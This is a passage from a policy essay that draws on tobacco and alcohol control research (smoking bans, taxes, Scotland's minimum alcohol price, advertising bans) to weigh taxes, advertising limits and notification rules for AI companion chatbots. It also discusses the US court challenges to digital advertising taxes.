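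The averages also hide large differences between places. In the studies of smoking bans and prevalence, chance accounts for almost none of the variation in results. Smoking prevalence in the Canadian city of Saskatoon fell from 24.1% to 18.2% in the year after its ban, while several national bans in Europe had no significant effect on prevalence. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bans have a larger effect where there was little tobacco control before. The odds ratio of 0.81 is an average of these results, so a government that adopts a ban may see a much larger or smaller effect.

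### Separating measures that arrive together

Governments often change several policies at about the same time, and news coverage of a new law may itself persuade people to quit. Wilson and colleagues note that even when policies begin on different dates, researchers often can't work out what each one contributed.

One solution is to compare countries with different mixtures of policies. Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, did this for 175 countries between 2009 and 2017. They used the World Health Organization's scores for each country's smoking bans, pack warnings and advertising bans, which run from 2 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). They also calculated the share of average income needed to buy half a pack of cigarettes a day. Then they estimated how each of these four numbers related to smoking in the following year,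 holding the other three constant.

A one-point improvement in the score for warnings was associated with a 2.1% relative fall in smoking, compared with 1.8% for advertising bans and 1.0% for smoking bans. Smoking bans rank last of the three here but first in the 2024 review. Neither ranking disproves the other, because a point for warnings does not represent the same amount of policy as a point for bans. When the cost of smoking half a pack a day rose by 10 percentage points of average income, smoking fell by about 9% among men and 6% among women.

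Flor and colleagues estimated how many fewer smokers there would have been in 2017 if 155 countries had adopted stricter policies in 2009. A high minimum price for cigarettes would have reduced the number by about 53 million, the strictest bans and warnings by about 49 million, and both together by about 100 million. These countries had 924 million smokers, so about nine out of ten would still have been smoking even with all these measures at full strength.

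Flor and colleagues say that adopting these policies together amplifies their benefits, but their calculation doesn't show this. The combined figure of 100 million is slightly less than the sum of the two separate figures. Their statistical model also has no term for one policy strengthening another, so it could not have detected amplification. There is little sign of it in the 2024 review either, where two studies of places that combined smoking bans, taxes and warnings give an odds ratio of 0.84, no better than the average for a ban alone.

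The case for combining measures is that their effects seem to roughly add up and that a package is less likely to fail completely. Among the studies that Akter and colleagues described in words, 19 of 21 on combined programmes reported fewer smokers, compared with 24 of 30 on taxes and 13 of 19 on campaigns.

### The ranking for alcohol

The standard reference on alcohol policy is *Alcohol: No Ordinary Commodity* (Babor, Casswell and colleagues, 2023), now in its third edition. In it, ten researchers used their judgement, rather than a calculation, to rate 69 policy options on how well they work, how much research supports them, how many people they reach and what they cost. They found evidence that 53 were effective.

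Their top category, "best practices", includes taxes that make alcohol less affordable, limits on the hours and places of sale, minimum purchase ages and government monopolies on sales. It also includes a complete ban on marketing and some measures against drink-driving, such as intensive breath testing. Minimum prices, partial marketing bans and treatment are in the second category. The ineffective options include information-only programmes and the industry's voluntary advertising codes.

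A working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, reached similar conclusions. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* (Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues, 2025) reports sufficient evidence that people drink less when governments raise taxes, minimum prices or minimum ages, limit the number of outlets or their opening hours, or impose strong marketing bans. The evidence on discount bans was inadequate.

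Alcohol policies have effects about as modest as those of tobacco policies. According to the meta-analysis *Reducing alcohol use through alcohol control policies in the general population*, doubling alcohol taxes reduces drinking by about 10%, and closing shops for one more day a week reduces it by 3.6%. Total prohibition has a larger effect. Gapstur and colleagues cite an estimate that drinking in the United States fell by 70% at the start of Prohibition in 1920, then settled at 30% to 40% below its earlier level.

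Reviewers disagree about restricting alcohol marketing. In *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, Guindon, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 32 earlier reviews and found consistent evidence for limits on availability, but too little on marketing rules to draw a conclusion. Babor and colleagues give a complete ban on alcohol marketing their top rating, partly because advertising bans worked for tobacco, though they acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied a complete ban for alcohol. The alcohol ranking of marketing bans therefore does not independently confirm the tobacco ranking.

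| Lever | Tobacco | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Fewer smokers, more quitting | Less drinking |
| Limits on place and time | Fewer smokers | Less drinking |
| Minimum age | No clear effect | Less drinking among the young |
| Marketing bans | Linked to less smoking across countries | Disputed, with few direct studies |
| Warnings | More quitting, probably overestimated | Little evidence of any change |
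| Public campaigns | Fewer smokers | Some value against drink-driving |
| Education | Too few studies to rank | Weak when it only gives information |

The evidence on tobacco and alcohol agrees most on taxes and on restricting where or when people can buy or use the product. It differs most on minimum ages, perhaps partly because good tobacco studies are lacking. *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia*, a review that covers both products, found only one relevant review of tobacco age limits, which was about how to enforce them. Babor and colleagues say age limits on alcohol work where governments enforce them consistently.

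### What this can tell a regulator about a new product

Over decades, measures against cigarettes and alcohol mostly had effects of 3% to 16% each, so a single rule for AI companions is unlikely to halve their use. The record also suggests that regulators have reason to be sceptical of voluntary codes and of information on its own.

Evidence from tobacco and alcohol can't predict the size of a policy's effect, even for a familiar product. The meta-analysis of alcohol policies predicts that drinking would fall by anywhere from 1% to 18.5% in the next country to double its alcohol tax. The uncertainty must be greater still for a chatbot that many people use for free, at home and at any hour. Gapstur and colleagues warn that nearly all the studies of availability limits and marketing bans predate digital marketing and online sales, so their findings may be less relevant even to alcohol today.

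A regulator also has to decide which outcome matters. Almost any reduction in smoking improves health, so the share of people who smoke is a sensible target for cigarette policy. AI companions did the average user little harm in trials, so reducing the number of users could achieve very little. If the aim is to help the minority who become dependent, evidence on quitting is a closer guide than evidence on prevalence, and it supports different measures. If the aim is to stop children from forming the habit, the relevant evidence is on starting, which is the most limited.

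A measure without a rating may still work. An older table of alcohol policies, the National Academies' *Ratings of Policy-Relevant Strategies and Interventions*, has a question mark for the effectiveness of minimum prices because hardly anyone had studied them. Scotland then introduced a minimum price in 2018, researchers tracked the results, and by 2025 Gapstur and colleagues considered the evidence sufficient. Most measures for AI companions would also get a question mark today.

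Governments could learn which measures work for chatbots sooner than they did for tobacco. If US states' chatbot laws differ in content and start date, researchers can compare the states, as long as someone measures chatbot use before each law takes effect. They would need to keep measuring for well over 15 months to find out whether any change lasts.

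## Could a tax work on a product that is often free?

A tax on subscriptions would barely reduce the use of AI companions, because most people talk to chatbots without paying. A tax more like the one on cigarettes would charge the company for each hour of conversation, so keeping people talking would cost it money. A US state that tried this would probably be sued, as Maryland, Chicago and Illinois have been over their taxes on digital advertising and social media.

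### How a cigarette tax reduces smoking

Governments usually collect tobacco tax from the manufacturer or importer, as a fixed amount per pack, a percentage of the price, or both. The company then raises its prices. It may raise the price of premium brands by more than the tax, because their buyers are loyal, and the price of the cheapest brands by less, to keep poorer smokers from quitting. A fixed amount per pack narrows the price gap between premium and cheap brands, so smokers save less by switching to a cheaper one.

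When tobacco prices rise, some smokers quit, others smoke less and some teenagers never start. According to *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia*, a 10% price rise reduces tobacco consumption by 4% to 5%, which matches the usual price elasticity estimates of about −0.4 in rich countries and −0.5 elsewhere. For alcohol, the same price rise reduces consumption by 5.1% to 7.7%. Tax is only part of the price, so doubling a tax has a much smaller effect than doubling the price would.

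Young people respond most to changes in cigarette prices. Levy, Cadham and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada before and after nicotine vaping product*, used a computer model of Canadian smoking with price elasticities from earlier research. For the share of people who smoke, they used −0.6 at ages 15 to 20 but only −0.1 at ages 35 to 64, so a 20% price rise would reduce that share by 12% in the younger group and 2% in the older one. Teenagers have less money and are less likely to be dependent already. Poorer smokers also tend to respond more strongly than richer ones.

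### Are tobacco taxes unfair, and do they cause smuggling?

Tobacco tax takes a larger share of income from a poor pack-a-day smoker than from a rich one. But poorer smokers also cut down more in response to the tax, so they get more of the health benefit. This is a better answer to the tobacco industry's warnings about inequality than the one in the dementia review, which dismisses them on the grounds that tobacco has become more affordable in poorer countries. Average incomes can rise without poor smokers earning any more. Those who keep smoking are left with less money, and the tax is easier to defend if the government spends some of the proceeds on them.

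Raising a cigarette tax normally increases revenue. Suppose a pack costs $10, of which $5 is tax, and the government adds another dollar of tax. The price rises by 10%, and with an elasticity of −0.4, sales fall by 4%. For every 100 packs sold before the increase, the government collected $500. It now collects $6 on each of 96 packs, or $576.

Smuggling can undo this, since illegal cigarettes carry no tax. The amount of smuggling depends heavily on enforcement. In the UK, the illegal share of the cigarette market fell from about a fifth in 2000 to roughly a tenth over the following decade or so, while taxes stayed among the highest in Europe. In Australia, by contrast, tobacco revenue has more than halved since 2019–20, partly because so many smokers now buy illegal cigarettes.

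### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Since May 2018, sellers in Scotland have had to charge a minimum price for each unit of alcohol, which is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. The minimum was 50 pence until September 2024, when it rose to 65 pence. A three-litre bottle of strong cider contains about 22 units, so the 50 pence minimum set its lowest legal price at about £11. Shops had often charged less than half that. Drinks in pubs already cost more than the minimum, so the policy mainly affected cheap, strong alcohol from shops, which the heaviest drinkers buy most. The extra money goes to sellers and producers, whereas revenue from a tax would have gone to the government.

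Public Health Scotland, the national health agency, led the official evaluation. In the main study of deaths, published in *The Lancet* in 2023, Grant Wyper and colleagues estimated how many people in Scotland would have died from conditions caused entirely by alcohol without the policy. They based the estimate on earlier trends and on England, which had no minimum price. Up to the end of 2020, these deaths were 13.4% lower than estimated (confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%), or about 156 fewer a year. Hospital admissions were 4.1% lower, but the data were also compatible with no change.

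The dispute is mostly about the comparison with England. Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland rose from 1,020 in 2019 to 1,190 in 2020, so critics could reasonably question whether any lives were saved. Deaths rose even faster in England during the pandemic, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that the pandemic affected drinkers in both countries in much the same way, which is hard to check.

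The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because alcohol sales fell by only about 3%. Deaths could fall by much more than sales if the heaviest drinkers cut down most. But the evaluation found no clear evidence that people dependent on alcohol drank less, and some spent less on food to afford alcohol. Heavy drinkers who were not yet dependent may account for much of the benefit. The dementia review gives minimum pricing its highest confidence grade, citing consistent results from two countries. I put more weight on the direction of the effect than on the 13.4% figure.

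### A tax on subscriptions

The most obvious counterpart to tobacco and alcohol taxes is a sales tax on AI companion subscriptions. The company would collect it, and subscribers would pay most of it through higher prices.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tax raises subscription prices by 20% and subscribers respond as smokers do, with an elasticity of −0.4. Paid use then falls by 0.4 × 20% = 8%. If paying users account for 5% of all use, total use falls by 5% × 8% = 0.4%. Even if they account for 30%, because people who pay talk for longer, total use falls by only 2.4%.

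These figures are probably too high, because they assume that people who cancel stop talking to chatbots altogether. Many would presumably switch to the free version or to a rival. Smokers also switch when they can. Levy and colleagues compared Canadian smoking rates with what their model predicted without e-cigarettes and found that smoking fell faster once e-cigarettes were easy to buy. In one survey, the extra fall by 2020 was 15% overall, but 32% among men aged 15 to 24 and 52% among women of that age.

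Smokers had a less dangerous substitute, but someone who cancels a companion subscription may switch to a free app funded by advertisements, whose maker gains more from keeping them talking. A tax on companion apps alone would also miss most people who use AI for company, because they use general-purpose chatbots.

The elasticity of −0.4 comes from cigarettes and could be badly wrong for chatbots. Free alternatives should make subscribers more sensitive to price, while attachment to a particular character should make them less so. A company that has tried different prices on different users will know its elasticity much better than a legislator can.

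A tax on AI companions would have the least effect on teenagers, who respond most to tobacco taxes. They have to pay for every pack of cigarettes but can use a free chatbot without a bank card.

### Ending free access

A minimum price, like Scotland's, would ban free products. Elasticity is no use for predicting the effect, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. But people often respond strongly to a small charge for something that was free. In an experiment at Kenyan clinics, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas (2010) found that the share of pregnant women who took a mosquito net fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 US cents. Chatbot users in rich countries would find 60 cents easier to pay, but having to enter card details would put some of them off.

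A minimum price might therefore reduce use more than any ordinary tax. But it would shut out people who can't pay, some of whom have nobody else to talk to. If it covered general-purpose chatbots, it would also take a free tool away from students and jobseekers. Companies would keep the extra revenue, as Scottish retailers do, so they would have even more reason to make users attached enough to pay.

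### Making an extra hour less profitable

The remaining options tax the company, and their effect on engagement optimization depends on how they change the profit from keeping someone talking. Suppose an extra hour of conversation with a free user earns the company 10 cents from ads and costs it 4 cents in computing. The table shows what the company gains from that hour under each tax if it bears the tax itself.

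| Tax | Gain from one extra hour |
|---|---|
| No tax | 6 cents |
| 20% on subscriptions | 6 cents |
| 10% on advertising revenue | 5 cents |
| 50% on advertising revenue | 1 cent |
| 50 cents per user per month | 6 cents |
| 10 cents per hour of conversation | −4 cents |

#### Advertising revenue

Several US states have passed taxes on digital advertising, starting with Maryland in 2021. From January 2027, Illinois will charge companies 10% of their receipts from digital advertising in the state if those receipts exceed $1 million. WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026) reports that lawmakers expect the tax to raise $200 million to $800 million a year. Washington and Utah have also passed such taxes, according to TaxProf Blog's *Illinois Enacts Several New Digital Taxes* (2026).

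At 10%, a tax like this raises money without giving the company much reason to change its product. Some economists have proposed taxes meant to change how technology companies make money. In 2019 Paul Romer suggested a tax on digital advertising revenue that would rise with a company's size, to push the largest platforms towards subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson later proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. With the figures in the table, the extra hour would lose money only if the tax exceeded 60%.

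The company may pass the tax on to advertisers, however. After the UK introduced a 2% tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown there. A chatbot company could also avoid an advertising tax by taking a commission on products its chatbot recommends, unless the law counts that as advertising. If the company switched to subscriptions, as Romer hoped, it would gain less from long conversations but just as much from users' attachment, since attached users renew.

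#### A charge per user

Since January 2026, Chicago has charged social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user in the city beyond the first 100,000. According to a December 2026 WTTW News report on the mayor's proposed budget, the city expects to collect $48.6 million this year, nearly 57% more than it first forecast. At $6 per user per year, that is equivalent to about 8 million taxable accounts, or several for each resident. The mayor wants to spend most of the money on public health, including another mental health clinic.

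Illinois will introduce a similar fee in January 2027. At the rates for larger platforms, one with 2 million users in the state would pay $165,000 a month plus 50 cents for each user above the first million (KPMG, 2026). That comes to $665,000 a month, or about 33 cents per user.

The charge is the same for someone who visits once and someone who stays all night, so it gives the company no reason to shorten conversations. It could even lead the company to lengthen them. If a user brings in 40 cents a month and the charge is 50 cents, the company loses money on that user and must either drop them or earn more from them, perhaps by keeping them online for longer.

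The Illinois fee also lacks the mechanism that makes tobacco taxes work. Beecher Local's *'Half-baked' Illinois social media tax poised to tee up court challenges* (2026) explains that the law forbids companies to raise prices or add charges to make Illinois users pay the fee. This saves users money, but it also gives them no financial reason to use the product less. Companies may recover the money elsewhere. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, predicts that Chicago's charge will make advertising more expensive for local businesses.

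The Illinois fee would not apply to most chatbots. It covers only services that primarily let users interact with content made by other users, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description. The fee might apply to Character.AI, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. A law written for chatbots could use a different definition, but companies might still split a product into several apps to keep each below the threshold.

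#### Time or messages

A tax on hours or messages would rise with use, as cigarette taxes do. At 10 cents an hour, a company would owe about 25 cents a month for someone who talks to its chatbot for five minutes a day and $9 for someone who talks for three hours a day. Follow-up questions and guilt-inducing farewells that prolong conversations would add to the tax bill. The company could absorb the cost, charge heavy users or stop encouraging them to stay.

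Use would be fairly easy to measure, because companies already track the computing that each conversation requires, but the tax would also be easy to avoid. If the government taxed messages, companies could have their chatbots send fewer, longer ones. If it taxed minutes, companies would argue about whether idle time counts. Users could also move to foreign apps or run an open model on their own computers, where there is no company to tax.

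A larger problem is that time is a poor measure of harm. In the experiment where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, those who had used them most each day did not benefit more. A tax on time would also fall on someone who spends three hours learning Spanish, unless the law could distinguish that from companionship. And it would give the company a financial reason to end a long conversation with a suicidal user, so it would need an exemption for crises.

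Leaving the first half hour of each day untaxed would protect most casual users and concentrate the tax on long sessions. I think this is the most promising design if the aim is to change companies' behaviour, but a subscription company would still profit from users' attachment.

### Would such a tax survive in court?

In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative tribunal, ruled against the state's advertising tax in cases that Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock brought. It ordered the state to refund what they paid for 2022, with interest. Maryland had collected about $535.5 million from the tax by July, according to Avalara (2026), but had not spent it while the disputes continued. Comptroller Brooke Lierman, who collects the state's taxes, said she would keep defending the law.

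One ground for the decision was the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that bars states and cities from taxing an online service if they don't generally tax similar services provided by other means. Maryland taxed online advertisements but had no statewide tax on those in newspapers, on billboards or on television. The state argued that digital advertising was a different kind of business. The Maryland Tax Court disagreed in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), reasoning that purpose is what matters and that all advertising tries to get people to do something.

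The tax also broke constitutional limits on taxing interstate commerce, because its rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue. In the ruling's example, two companies each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. The one with worldwide revenue of $100 million would owe $250,000, while the one with just over $15 billion would owe $1 million. A state could avoid this problem by charging a flat rate on activity within its borders, as Illinois plans to do with its advertising tax. PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026) adds that, in one of the three cases, the exemption for news media also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

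A tax on chatbots might do better under the 1998 law because its offline equivalent is less obvious. In an Arizona case discussed in the Maryland ruling, a court let the state tax payroll software because automation had changed the service, even though the state had not taxed the same work when clerks did it. A state could argue that a companion likewise automates conversation. The company would answer, using Maryland's test of purpose, that people also go to counsellors and telephone helplines for comfort, and the state doesn't tax those.

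Another approach is to include chatbots in a broader tax. In 2019, an Illinois court upheld Chicago's amusement tax on streaming services because the city also taxed comparable offline entertainment. Chicago has put its social media charge under the same tax. NetChoice has sued, arguing that the city imposes nothing comparable on similar offline services, according to Reed Smith's *NetChoice Is First to Challenge Chicago’s Social Media Amusement Tax*. The next hearing is due on 8 December.

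NetChoice has also challenged both Illinois measures, arguing that they single out particular publishers for worse treatment. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on that basis before. In 1936 it rejected a Louisiana tax that applied only to newspapers with a circulation above 20,000. A tax that applies only to companies above a certain number of users is open to the same objection. Talamonti (2026), in *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee*, also reports a complaint that Chicago and Illinois would tax the same users twice. A state legislator has introduced bills to repeal both Illinois measures.

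Congress could avoid some of these obstacles, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts only states and local governments. A federal tax would also apply equally in every state, so companies could not lower their bill by claiming that their users live in a different one. The tax would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and Congress would have to decide which conversations to tax.

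## Would advertising restrictions reduce use?

A ban on advertisements for companion apps might stop some people from starting to use them, but it would have little effect on the general-purpose chatbots that most people use when they want company from AI. Chatbots also carry advertisements for other products, and some send messages prompting users to return. Tobacco research offers much less guidance on restricting these two practices.

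### What tobacco advertising bans did to smoking

The most recent review, *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examined 16 studies and found that the odds of being a smoker were 20% lower under a ban (confidence interval 5% to 32%). In a country where 20% of adults smoke, that would reduce the smoking rate to about 17%. The risk of starting to smoke was 37% lower (18% to 52%). Bans had no clear effect on quitting (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.40).

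This pattern would make sense if advertising mainly recruits new smokers, since people who are dependent on nicotine need little reminding to smoke. But only three studies measured quitting and four measured starting. Most of the 16 were observational and had no direct comparison group, according to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal. Where smoking was already declining, a ban can appear to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway.

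*The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* (Palali and van Ours, 2019) contradicts the 37% figure. It used survey data from 11 European countries on the age at which people began smoking. The countries had introduced their policies at different times, which made it possible to check whether fewer people started after each one. Higher prices discouraged men from starting, but advertising bans had no detectable effect on either sex.

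### Why partial bans may fail

A company spends first on the advertisements that bring in the most customers, so each further million dollars brings in fewer. If a government bans television advertising, the company can move the money to magazines, posters and shops, where it will still bring in customers, but not as many. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* compares this to road closures, each of which pushes the same traffic onto fewer roads and makes them more congested. A ban therefore has more effect as it covers more channels. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* points out that the company may even spend more in total to make up for lost sales.

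The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) covers 15 studies of this ban, and only five detected a statistically significant fall in smoking. Spending on print advertisements rose sharply after the ban. The ban also ended a rule that had made broadcasters air roughly one anti-smoking message for every five cigarette advertisements, so smokers lost the warnings along with the advertising. Evidence presented to the US government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health indicated that, after a 1998 legal settlement removed cigarette billboards, companies moved the money into shops and advertising increased in magazines with many young readers.

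Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, tested whether broader advertising bans reduce tobacco use more than narrower ones. They studied bans in 22 rich countries across seven channels: television, radio, print, outdoor advertising, cinema, shops and sponsorship. They called a ban limited if it covered three or four channels and comprehensive if it covered five or more. Comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans had little or no effect.

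This result is more fragile than it looks. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, notes that comprehensive bans had no clear effect over the full period from 1970 to 1992. Saffer and Chaloupka found an effect only when they restricted the analysis to 1984 onwards. Their reason was that few countries had changed their laws before then, but they chose the later period after seeing the first result.

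Blecher repeated the test with newer data from 51 countries, 30 of them developing, and again found that only comprehensive bans reduced smoking. In the developing countries alone, limited bans also seemed to reduce smoking, but by much less. The evidence for that exception is weak, because only one of those countries had a limited ban in 1990 and none did in 2005. The National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* (2016) later analyzed 66 countries and found that comprehensive bans cut consumption by 11.7% overall and by 28.3% in low- and middle-income countries.

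The economist Jon Nelson has argued that declines in smoking may lead to advertising bans rather than result from them, because governments ban advertising once smokers are too few to put up much political resistance. When Nelson allowed for this in data from 20 rich countries, bans had no significant effect on smoking. Blecher replies that Nelson's model omits changes that affected every country at once, such as growing disapproval of smoking.

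Most of the bans that Saad and colleagues reviewed were partial. If partial bans do almost nothing, they can't have lowered the odds of smoking by 20%, so part of that reduction probably has other causes. *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries*, a modelling study, assumes that an intermediate ban reduces consumption by only 1% and gives a range of 5% to 23.5% for a full ban. The lower half of that range seems more likely, given the results from rich countries.

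### Why earlier reviewers were unconvinced

Hoffman and Tan (2015), in *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control*, found four earlier reviews of advertising bans that met their quality standard. None showed a clear reduction in smoking. One of the four, by Quentin and colleagues, found lower consumption in 18 of 24 studies, but the fall was statistically significant in only ten. If bans made no difference, about half the studies should have pointed each way, so 18 out of 24 is mildly encouraging, though less so because 15 of them were about the same American ban.

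Tobacco companies added to the confusion. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes studies from the 1980s, published by an advertising association, that found no significant change in smoking after bans. These studies didn't account for the fact that smoking might have been higher without the bans. But some doubts come from academic research. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking* concludes that neither partial nor complete bans reduce smoking or drinking among adults or young people.

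The evidence for alcohol is weaker still. Gapstur and colleagues judged it sufficient to show that "strong" marketing bans reduce drinking, but they call a ban strong if it covers all types of drink in just one major medium. Saffer and Chaloupka would class a cigarette ban that narrow as weak. Gapstur and colleagues found no informative study of a comprehensive alcohol ban. The closest was a study of Norway's 1975 ban on marketing most alcoholic drinks in all media, after which people drank 7.1% less than expected.

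*Do alcohol control policies work?* describes a stricter 2014 review that found only three suitable studies of long-term drinking, the newest from 1991, and drew no conclusion. Saffer and Dave (2002) estimate in *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans* that one additional ban reduces drinking by 5% to 8%. They also find that countries are more likely to ban alcohol advertising when people drink more, the reverse of what Nelson suggested for tobacco. A simple comparison of countries would therefore make alcohol bans look less effective than they are.

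### Advertisements for companions

Advertisements for companion apps are the closest counterpart to cigarette advertisements because they try to persuade people to start using the product. Companies can advertise in social media feeds, through paid influencers and in app store search results. In early 2023, for example, Replika ran social media advertisements that promised erotic chat.

An app store listing also promotes an app, and its age rating tells parents and teenagers whom the app is for. When Elon Musk's company xAI added a flirtatious anime character called Ani to its Grok app in July 2025, Apple's App Store still rated Grok as suitable from age 12. A ban on paid advertisements would not cover such listings or the clips of conversations that users post without being paid, which can also promote a companion.

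The tobacco treaty deals with this problem by defining advertising broadly to include any commercial communication with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, directly or indirectly. A similar definition for companions would cover influencers and sponsored characters, but not a teenager who shares a funny chat with friends.

A broad ban can still leave gaps. Kasza, Hyland and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Tobacco Marketing Regulations on Reducing Smokers’ Exposure to Advertising*, surveyed smokers before and after the UK banned most tobacco marketing in 2003. The share who often noticed things promoting smoking fell from 20% in 2002 to 5% in 2008. But 29% still noticed advertisements in shops, which the law had not fully restricted. For companions, the equivalent of shops might be app stores or general-purpose chatbots with a companion mode.

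General-purpose chatbots are the main obstacle to reducing use through advertising restrictions. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and hardly needs advertising to become known. Goutbeek (2026) observes in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that many people who come to rely on a chatbot as a friend or partner weren't looking for one, but began using it for work and gradually came to trust it. Banning advertisements for AI companionship would not have stopped these people, because such advertisements did not recruit them.

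A government could instead restrict what companies promise. Canada's tobacco law banned advertisements that associated smoking with a lifestyle but allowed factual ones aimed at adults. A similar law could let chatbot companies advertise help with spreadsheets but not a girlfriend who is always available. In the United States, such a law would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

Advertising restrictions could reduce use of newer apps by more than the tobacco figures suggest. Cigarette companies were already advertising so heavily that a little more or less made little difference, whereas an unknown app may depend on its first advertisements. A ban would therefore protect established companies from new competitors, including any that offered a less sycophantic companion.

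### Advertisements inside conversations

Here the chatbot carries advertisements for other businesses. This has no real counterpart in cigarettes, because tobacco companies make their money by selling cigarettes, not by selling smokers' attention. Removing these advertisements would change what the company earns when people talk to the chatbot, but it would not directly make them less inclined to do so.

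OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that they were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The August rate is still less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so advertising gives OpenAI only a modest reason to prolong any one person's conversations, though that reason will get stronger if revenue keeps growing.

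The advertisements appear in the free version and in Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that users of the free version can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI has also begun testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). If these agents can hold conversations of their own, a rule written for banners and links may not cover them.

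OpenAI has set its own limits on advertising. It does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, which it finds partly by predicting age from behaviour. It also does not place advertisements near sensitive content, such as conversations about personal health. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness and relationship distress, and list dating and sexual content among the categories that OpenAI restricted or disallowed at launch.

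If OpenAI keeps advertisements out of every conversation about loneliness, a lonely user's three-hour chat brings in no advertising revenue and costs the company money to run. But a user who feels attached to ChatGPT will probably also ask it about holidays and washing machines, and advertisements can appear in those conversations. Limits on where advertisements appear therefore weaken the incentive to prolong emotional conversations but don't remove the incentive to create attachment.

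These limits also depend on the software recognizing a sensitive conversation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can do this reliably across billions of personal messages. OpenAI can also change its own rules, as companies under financial pressure often do. A law could make the existing limits binding, and a company that already follows them would have to change little.

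Goutbeek would go further and have the EU restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Goutbeek argues that advertising rewards companies for gaining users' trust as well as for prolonging conversations. People tell a sympathetic chatbot about their fears and relationships, which helps advertisers target them, and they may be easier to persuade once they trust it. Like a tax, such a rule would miss most emotional use if it covered only companion apps, and it would remove funding for many unrelated conversations if it covered every chatbot.

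A ban on advertisements inside chats would also leave companies other ways to profit from those chats. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. To remove this incentive, a law would have to restrict how companies use chatbot conversations to choose advertisements, wherever those advertisements appear.

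The main objection to all these rules is that companies that sell subscriptions also profit from attachment. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can switch to a rival without leaving anyone behind. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment makes users reluctant to switch anyway. Two of Goutbeek's examples involve products people paid for. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, attached users protested and the company restored it within days, initially for paying customers. Replika also restored erotic roleplay, a paid feature, after its removal distressed users.

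Banning advertisements would therefore discourage long conversations more than attachment, but the trials so far give more reason to worry about attachment. A company that lost its advertising revenue might also end free access, which would have the same drawbacks as a minimum price.

### Messages that call the user back

A notification from an AI companion promotes it to someone who already uses it. Tobacco companies similarly sent smokers letters and emails with special offers, and the UK's 2003 ban covered the emails. But those offers did not look like messages from a friend or refer to the smoker's own life.

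Cigarette displays in shops may be a better guide to the effect. Kasza and colleagues cite evidence that these displays make smokers' attempts to quit less likely to succeed. A message from an AI companion could have the same effect on someone who has decided to stop using it. But Saad and colleagues found no clear link between advertising bans and quitting, so removing prompts may do little for established users. Their studies covered advertising to the general public, though, and a personal message on a phone is probably harder to ignore.

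A law could require companies to leave notifications off until the user turns them on, or forbid messages written in the character's voice. New York passed a law in 2024 that stops social media companies from notifying minors about their algorithmic feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The same rule would be easy to write for companions. It should also cover emails and texts, since companies would otherwise switch channels, as cigarette makers did, and it should allow reminders that users have asked for. Attempts to keep someone talking need separate rules.

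A rule restricting notifications is unusually easy to test before it becomes law. A company can turn off notifications for a random half of its users and compare how often each half returns, how long they talk and how many stop using the app. Companies routinely run tests like this to increase use. A regulator could require them to run one and publish the results, and would know within a few months whether the rule was worth having.

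## Do warnings and "this is an AI" reminders protect users?

Reminding people that a chatbot is an AI does almost nothing, because nearly all of them already know. Warning them about sycophancy makes them trust the chatbot slightly less, but in the main experiment it did not reliably change how they judged their own quarrels. Picture warnings on cigarette packs led some smokers to try quitting, but the reminders that New York and California now require for AI companions have little in common with them.

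### What made cigarette warnings work

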